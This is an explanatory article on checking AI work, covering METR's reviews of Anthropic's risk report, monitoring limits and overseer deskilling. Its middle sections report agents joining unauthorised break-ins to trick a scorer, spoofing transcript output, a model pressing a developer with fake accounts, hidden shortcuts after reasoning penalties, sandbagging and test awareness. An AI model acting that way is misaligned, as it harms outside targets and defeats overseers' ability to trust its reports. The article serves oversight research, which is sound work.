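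The Swedish trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it can't show how much the remaining radiologist adds overall. The decisions not to call back the 301 women suggest that radiologists prevent many false alarms. Gommers said that the results don't support replacing radiologists, because the procedure still needs at least one to read each scan.

### Paying attention when errors are rare

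The remaining radiologist has a tedious job. Among scans that scored 1 to 7, radiologists found about one cancer per 5,000 scans. At 50 scans an hour, that is roughly 100 hours of reading for each cancer. These scans made up about two-thirds of readings in the AI group, and if radiologists had skipped them, they would have missed six of the 244 cancers that screening found. A health service could reasonably decide to spend those hours elsewhere, but the trial didn't test what would happen if it did.

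Naito (2026) notes in *Flow-by-Flow* that people check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of the errors that remain. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. Doctors may lose some of their skill in the same way.

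Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton business school, make an economic argument that vigilance costs more as errors become rarer. Suppose a careful check costs a reviewer £2 worth of effort, and the employer pays a bonus for each error found. The check is worth the reviewer's effort only if

bonus × chance of an error > £2

The bonus has to be more than £40 if one decision in 20 is wrong, and more than £10,000 if one in 5,000 is wrong. The employer could pay reviewers for their time instead, but it can't easily tell a reviewer who looked carefully and found nothing from one who just clicked "approve". A more accurate AI can therefore make careful human checking unaffordable even when its remaining errors are still serious.

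Rules that require a person to approve everything don't change this calculation. Naito thinks human review can keep pace in a hospital, where the staff is fixed and the hospital controls how many patients they see. An app that anyone can download has no such limit. If Nolla's users increased tenfold, a 10% audit would take doctors ten times as many hours.

Mitchell and colleagues want employers to rotate overseers and train them to recognise fatigue, and want developers to build in pauses that make people think before they approve. An employer could also plant known errors among the real cases, as some image-labelling projects did to catch careless workers. If one case in 50 contained a planted error, the bonus in the example would need to be only about £100, and the employer would learn how many errors each reviewer misses. Reviewers would still practise only on the kinds of error that somebody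 had thought to plant.

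## How outside reviewers judged Anthropic's claim that its models are low-risk

In October 2026 the research group METR published its verdict on Anthropic's attempt to predict whether an AI model would sabotage the company that runs it. No records exist to check such a prediction against, whereas a hospital can test a screening AI on old scans because doctors later learned which women had cancer. A reviewer has to predict the model's behaviour in situations that haven't happened yet, including some where it has more power and less supervision than in any test.

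### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the models the company had on 15 July. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. One part of the report deals with **misalignment**, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic considered eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. For example, it might hold back effort on safety research, hide a weakness in code for a later model to use, or copy itself to computers outside the company's control.

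Anthropic rated the overall risk "low". Its previous rating was "very low", and it raised it because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The argument treats three kinds of misalignment separately:

| Kind of misalignment | What Anthropic claims | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
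| Known, because staff have seen it in current models | The expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, in most situations | It very probably doesn't exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, only in particular situations | The expected harm is low | Likely |

The evidence includes Anthropic's experience with earlier models trained in similar ways, tests of the new models' behaviour, and monitoring of how staff use them. Researchers had also deliberately trained some models to misbehave, and found the misbehaviour easy to spot.

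Much of this amounts to saying that Anthropic looked for severe misalignment and found none. The argument therefore depends on another of its claims, that the models are unlikely to be able to get round its oversight unnoticed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous fault, and that monitoring never raises a false alarm. If monitoring would catch the fault 90% of the time but has caught nothing, the chance falls to

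(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1%

If monitoring would catch the fault only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 8%. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### Why METR agreed but found the evidence inadequate

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report, and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

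These two verdicts are compatible, because a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong together. In a made-up example, suppose that safeguards would fail half the time. The chance of a catastrophe is then half the chance that the model is misaligned, multiplied by the chance that a misaligned model would be able to cause one:

| Chance that the model is misaligned | If the chance that it is able is 1% | If the chance that it is able is 50% |
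|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 0.25% | 12.5% |

In the middle column, a reviewer can call the risk low because the model's ability is limited, even without knowing whether the chance of misalignment is 1% or 50%. In the last column, the same reviewer can't say whether the risk is small or alarming, because a conclusion of low risk now depends on the evidence about misalignment, which hasn't changed.

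METR had reached a similar verdict in May, when it agreed with Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report, which relied partly on a staff survey with few respondents and counted one missing answer as a "no". It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests, which suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields.

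In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research. Anthropic had released several newer models by then, and the July argument could not simply carry over to them because it relied on the limited abilities of the earlier models.

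The argument also depends on measuring ability correctly. A model that deliberately did badly on tests, which researchers call **sandbagging**, would look less capable than it was. Anthropic acknowledges in its list of limitations that its models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, and that dangerous abilities could appear suddenly as models grow.

### When a model says it is being tested

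Reviewers can put a model in a tempting situation and watch what it does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this by accident in July 2026, when it gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to accept malicious code.

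AISI published its own analysis in October. When it replayed the scenario, attacks were no less frequent if the model was told that the target was a real, unrelated person. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the decline in attacks, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

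The disagreement matters because the two explanations can produce the same test results. Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises a test, and attacks 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of tests, it attacks in

20% × 10% = 2%

of them. A newer model that recognises 95% of tests attacks in only 0.5%. It looks four times safer, although both models would attack equally often in real use if they took it for real.

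Researchers can compare runs in which a model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In March, METR (2026) had warned in a review of an earlier Anthropic report that awareness of being tested could weaken alignment tests.

A model may also behave worse because it thinks its surroundings are not real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four other cases in which Claude broke into outside systems. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless in discounting signs that their surroundings were real. A reviewer who sees an attack in a test therefore has to ask what the model believed at the time. A mistaken belief does little to excuse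 Mythos 5, since telling it the truth in AISI's replay made no difference.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and reviewers read it to find out why a model did something. If a coding agent changes a test so that its broken program passes, the reasoning might show whether it misread the task or knew it was cheating.

This evidence becomes less reliable if training punishes what a model writes in its reasoning. A model penalized for reasoning about shortcuts can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Training makes both more likely, because either one avoids the penalty.

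*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google made this mistake by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts taken without a mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have thought that training had fixed most of the problem. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

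Anthropic's risk report discusses training that exposed models' written reasoning to grading. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in a commentary on the report that this had happened "quite a lot". Written reasoning is still useful after such training, because a written plan to cheat is strong evidence against a model however it was trained. Reasoning without such a plan is weaker evidence of good behaviour, and weaker still if training has penalised models for writing plans down.

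### How METR investigated 1,200 agents

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while they were supposed to be doing separate cybersecurity exercises. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate how the agents had behaved and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the work. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, and OpenAI supplied around 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning.

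noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents had posted more than 70,000 messages. At 30 seconds per message, three people working eight hours a day would need more than three weeks to read them all, not counting the transcripts. METR's three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, according to the statement reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

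AI models therefore did most of the reading. They sorted transcripts, searched them for behaviour such as attempts to deceive people, and wrote up what they found. The investigators looked more closely at important moments, such as the discovery of the message board. They also analysed the agents' written reasoning and found that agents had most often joined the attack to learn how the exercise's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

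The investigators mostly used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which they estimated was responsible for about 5% of the activity under investigation. Its summaries could understate how bad the agents' behaviour was. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made the change look harmless. The AI that wrote up the case didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI, asked to review the write-up, suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved it.

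The investigators found no outright lies in either account and no evidence that either AI had deliberately played down the deception. But anyone who relied on the accounts alone would have got the wrong impression. In serious cases, people have to read the original transcript. A second opinion from another developer's model might also help.

The transcripts could also be wrong, because some agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. More than 96, or over 7%, contained false output. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused instead printed "SPOOFTEST" at once. All the fakes the investigators saw were obvious trials like this one. Agents had also tried to alter the original source of the transcripts, but the investigators found no case in which one had succeeded. A more careful fake would have been harder to notice, and an AI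 that only summarises transcripts might repeat it as fact.

OpenAI also limited the investigation's scope. It covered only 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and some of the break-ins continued after the 13th, and it didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The investigators couldn't question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it, so they couldn't replay events with changed instructions, as AISI did with Mythos 5. They could read what agents wrote about their motives, but couldn't test whether those motives would have led to the same behaviour in other situations.

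Anthropic had even more transcripts to read. It first used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins by Claude and found three. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic discovered a fourth incident while gathering records to give METR. It then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. Reading those at five minutes each would take one person about 380 years of full-time work. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

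People can check such a search by reading a random sample of the transcripts the AI cleared. But, as with Utah's prescriptions, a clean sample can miss rare errors. Even if people found nothing wrong in 300 transcripts, the AI could still have misjudged up to 1% of the 9.2 million transcripts, or 92,000. People could also plant transcripts of known break-ins to see how many the AI finds.

### Access, independence and staff

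The conditions that companies have set for METR differ from one review to the next:

| Review | What METR could see | What the company could remove |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts, and conversations with staff | OpenAI could redact information. METR noted where a redaction mattered to its conclusions. |
| Anthropic's misalignment claim, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Anthropic could redact anything or block publication, and did neither. |
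| AI's effect on Anthropic's research, November 2026 | A private version of the risk report and extensive other internal data | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. |

The last review had the best access, but outsiders can check less of its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that might help its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. Readers have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, and METR acknowledges that much of it could plausibly be read in more than one way.

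Reviewers had sometimes had more access before. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw an unredacted draft and could interview staff, so it could ask how a test had worked, which a reviewer with only a finished report can't do.

Anthropic announced a new arrangement five days before the October review came out. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six METR evaluators now work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators must know how tests can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, and shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it for money. Employee-like access would help outsiders test whether staff understand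 the AI-written work they approve.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the evaluators to the officials whom regulators place inside banks, but those officials work for a government.

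METR's criticism of the risk report is evidence that METR doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic writes, especially since Anthropic could have blocked publication. But readers might never have learned of a review that Anthropic did block, so it is an improvement that the company no longer has this veto. METR still can't stop a release or prevent Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

The funding of outside reviews is another weak point. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the August investigation, although OpenAI provided the AI models that did the reading. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic also says that no standards yet exist for what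 such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Reviewers also need enough people to check the original records when an AI summary seems wrong. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers conducting or at least reviewing the investigations. This would let a small team concentrate on the most serious cases if the company's log is complete. Anthropic's log was incomplete until the company started collecting transcripts for METR.

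## What checking costs and who will be able to do it

METR's investigators left most of their reading to AI because there were too few of them to do it themselves. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect a similar shortage of checkers to hold back the whole economy. They argue that AI keeps making work cheaper to produce, but the cost of checking it depends on people's time and experience, which grow slowly if at all.

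### A model of doing and checking

The model lines up every task in the economy from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest. Having AI do task *i* costs

cost of doing = *i* ÷ *K*

where *K* combines computing power with the knowledge AI can draw on. If *K* doubles, every task costs half as much. Companies give a task to AI once this cost falls below a person's wage, *w*. Checking the result costs

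cost of checking = *w* × *t* ÷ *S*

Here *t* is the time a mistake takes to appear, which is a fraction of a second for code that won't run and years for a bad investment. *S* is the checker's experience, which helps them anticipate a bad outcome. Companies check a task only if checking costs less than a budget, *B*. The cost includes being responsible for the outcome until any mistake would appear, so an hour's review of a ten-year investment can still be expensive.

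Experienced checkers aren't always cheaper. If someone with twice the experience of another checker works twice as fast but earns three times as much, each check costs one and a half times as much.

The gap in the model is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. In a made-up example, *w* and *B* are both 1, and mistakes in task *i* take 10 × *i* years to appear. If *S* is 5, people can afford to check every task up to *i* = 0.5.

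| | AI can do cheaply | People can afford to check | AI does without an affordable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *K* = 0.4, *S* = 5 | 40% | 50% | 0% |
| *K* = 0.8, *S* = 5 | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| *K* = 0.8, *S* = 3 | 80% | 30% | 50% |

Experience falls in the last row because people gain it by doing the work that AI has taken over. In the model it settles at

*S* = (share of time on such work + share of time on practice) ÷ yearly rate at which experience fades

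If people spend half their time on this work and lose 10% of their experience a year, *S* is 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5. If AI cuts the work to 30% of their time, *S* drops to 3. The company could bring *S* back to 5 by giving everyone 20% of their time for practice, or it could leave *S* at 3 and raise its checking budget by two-thirds. Catalini and colleagues want stricter legal liability partly because a company that has to pay for damage will spend more on preventing it.

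Experts also help automate their own jobs, because each correction they make can become training data. The lawyers and doctors who write rubrics for Mercor are already doing this.

Catalini and colleagues don't estimate any of these quantities from data, so the model explains how a shortage could arise but not how bad it will be. They expect the gap to keep widening, but AI can also make checking cheaper. For example, it would have been impractical for anyone to read the Riemann proof, but programs could check it because it was written in Lean. This is a large cut in *t* in the model. How far the gap widens depends partly on how many other kinds of work people can make checkable in this way.

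### When AI checks AI

Companies can replace the human checker with an AI. In the model, this costs a fixed amount of computing divided by *K*, so it gets cheaper as AI improves. The formula leaves out *t*, so an AI can check a ten-year investment as cheaply as a line of code, even though it, like a human, can't see ten years ahead. Catalini and colleagues therefore think that AI checking often only appears to close the gap. An AI that learned from the same data as the one it checks will tend to accept the same mistakes. They represent this with a "correlation penalty", a number much larger than 1 that multiplies the rate at which AI systems drift away from what people want.

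The size of the penalty is an assumption. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 reports and 100 are wrong. A checker with different weaknesses might catch 80 of these, and one with nearly the same weaknesses might catch 20. Even the second checker helps, because it leaves 80 wrong reports instead of 100. But it does harm if the company trusts it enough to drop a better check or to release more work. If the company releases twice as many reports, 160 wrong ones get through.

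The evidence suggests the penalty varies a lot. The Lean checker that copied part of the official kernel's design had the same bug, while an independent one caught all the kernel mistakes found later. When Gorbett and Jana used one language model to check another, the checks did better than chance, which would be impossible if the two models always made the same mistakes. An AI checker can also simply miss errors. *The Verification Bottleneck* reports that AI found only 21% of the errors in scientific manuscripts, though newer models may do better.

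### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to a later stage of research.

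Those who saved time with AI estimated that they saved just under seven hours a week on average. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 89% of them spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking AI's output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. A quarter of seven hours is an hour and three-quarters, so checking needn't cancel out the gain.

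The results support the idea that the bottleneck moves, but only partly support the model's explanation of why. The later stages include physical experiments and data collection. If AI predicts what a protein does, even an experienced scientist has to make the protein and test it in a living system. Laboratories can be as scarce as expert judgement. Slower code reviews in software fit the model better, because reviewing code doesn't require a laboratory.

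The scientists estimated their own savings, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The scientists also came from online panels, which may include too many frequent AI users. A longer backlog could be harmless if most of the extra hypotheses aren't worth testing.

Usage records avoid some of these problems. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. On average, the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed greater expertise. They may have checked other answers without telling ChatGPT.

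### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge wrote *Ironies of Automation* (1983) about people who supervise automated industrial plants. A company automates a plant because a machine can run it better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure the machine is running it properly. The machine takes over the easy parts of the job and leaves the operator with the hard ones. Operators at the time got little practice, but they could draw on skills they had learned when they ran plants by hand. Bainbridge pointed out that the next generation would not have those skills.

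Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and add a further risk, that companies may treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well and train on it. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the agent learns to produce more of it. Something similar probably happened when OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up clicks, but Mitchell and colleagues have not observed it in agents and present it only as a possibility.

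### Programmers who learned with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. The study had 52 participants, all programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, able to write the full solution. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

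The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, about 15% of the marks (the paper gives the gap as 17%). A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. It was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill that a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. The programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them more. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent several minutes writing a single question to the assistant.

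How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal:

| What they did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with a question or two, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
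| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have scored higher anyway. The main comparison is stronger because people were assigned at random, but it covers one short session and a quiz straight afterwards, so it can't show whether a programmer who works with AI for five years ends up a worse reviewer. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with coding agents, which people can use without thinking much about what to ask.

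*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) gives similar evidence from logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. But participants chose whether to ask, so the gap may exist because weaker solvers asked more often.

### Endoscopists in Poland

Experts may also lose skills they already have. In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using AI that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and 22.4% of 648 patients after it. The true drop could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage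 points.

This observational study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with AI, so something else that changed at the clinics could have caused the drop. The clinics did 1,382 colonoscopies (including those with AI) in the second period, up from 795 in the first, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The result is a good reason to run a randomised trial, but it doesn't prove that AI made the doctors worse.

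### Fewer jobs for beginners

People can't gain experience at work if nobody hires them. Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in American occupations exposed to AI. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and was stable or grew where AI mostly supports people's judgement.

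Economists disagree about whether AI is the cause. ChatGPT came out in 2022, around the time US interest rates rose sharply and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations within the same firm, so a cutback that hit all of a firm's jobs equally can't explain their result. But a firm that needs to save money may stop hiring young programmers first, whether or not it uses AI. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys about chatbot use to employment records and found almost no effect on pay or hours in 11 exposed occupations. Their study covers the early years of chatbots, before agents could do much of a beginner's job.

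Even if AI is the cause, a fall in junior hiring doesn't show how many experts there will be in ten years. Companies might hire fewer juniors but train them better, or they might need fewer checkers. Catalini and colleagues' warning holds only if neither happens.

### Keeping people able to check

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty measures that might help. They didn't test any themselves, and the evidence from other research is uneven.

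Deliberate pauses have some of the best support. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people record their own decision before they see the AI's, or choose whether and when to see it. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had found that similar designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the AI's suggestions did, but that people liked the most effective designs least. A company that sells an AI agent therefore has a reason to leave those designs out.

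Reminding people to think about how they use AI may help too. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that such feedback made people hand over less of their thinking to an AI assistant.

An employer could monitor reviewers by planting known errors and by looking for people who approve increasingly complex work in the same few seconds. Mitchell and colleagues also propose two new, untested measures. One tracks whether reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise, and the other tracks whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires. They acknowledge that all this is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data. Mercor's contributors already work under similar monitoring.

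Regular practice without AI is the most direct answer to Bainbridge's problem. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. Mitchell and colleagues also want people to do their work unaided occasionally, but they cite no trial showing how much practice would keep an overseer of AI agents competent. Unaided practice may also be hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway.

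AI can also provide the practice. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a trial in which 54 learners studied programming with an ordinary chatbot, with an AI teacher that wouldn't give complete solutions, or in a simulated setting where they also ran and corrected their own code. The group in the simulated setting improved most. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the researchers were testing their own system, so this is only an early sign that simulated practice works.

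Catalini and colleagues rely heavily on such practice to replace beginners' jobs, but they admit that if people can simulate a task perfectly, AI can learn to do it too. Simulations can therefore teach beginners what experts already know, but the judgement needed for new problems still has to come from real work. Somebody also has to pay for the practice. In the example with the equations, it took 20% of everyone's time, and an employer who pays for that may lose the newly trained expert to a competitor.
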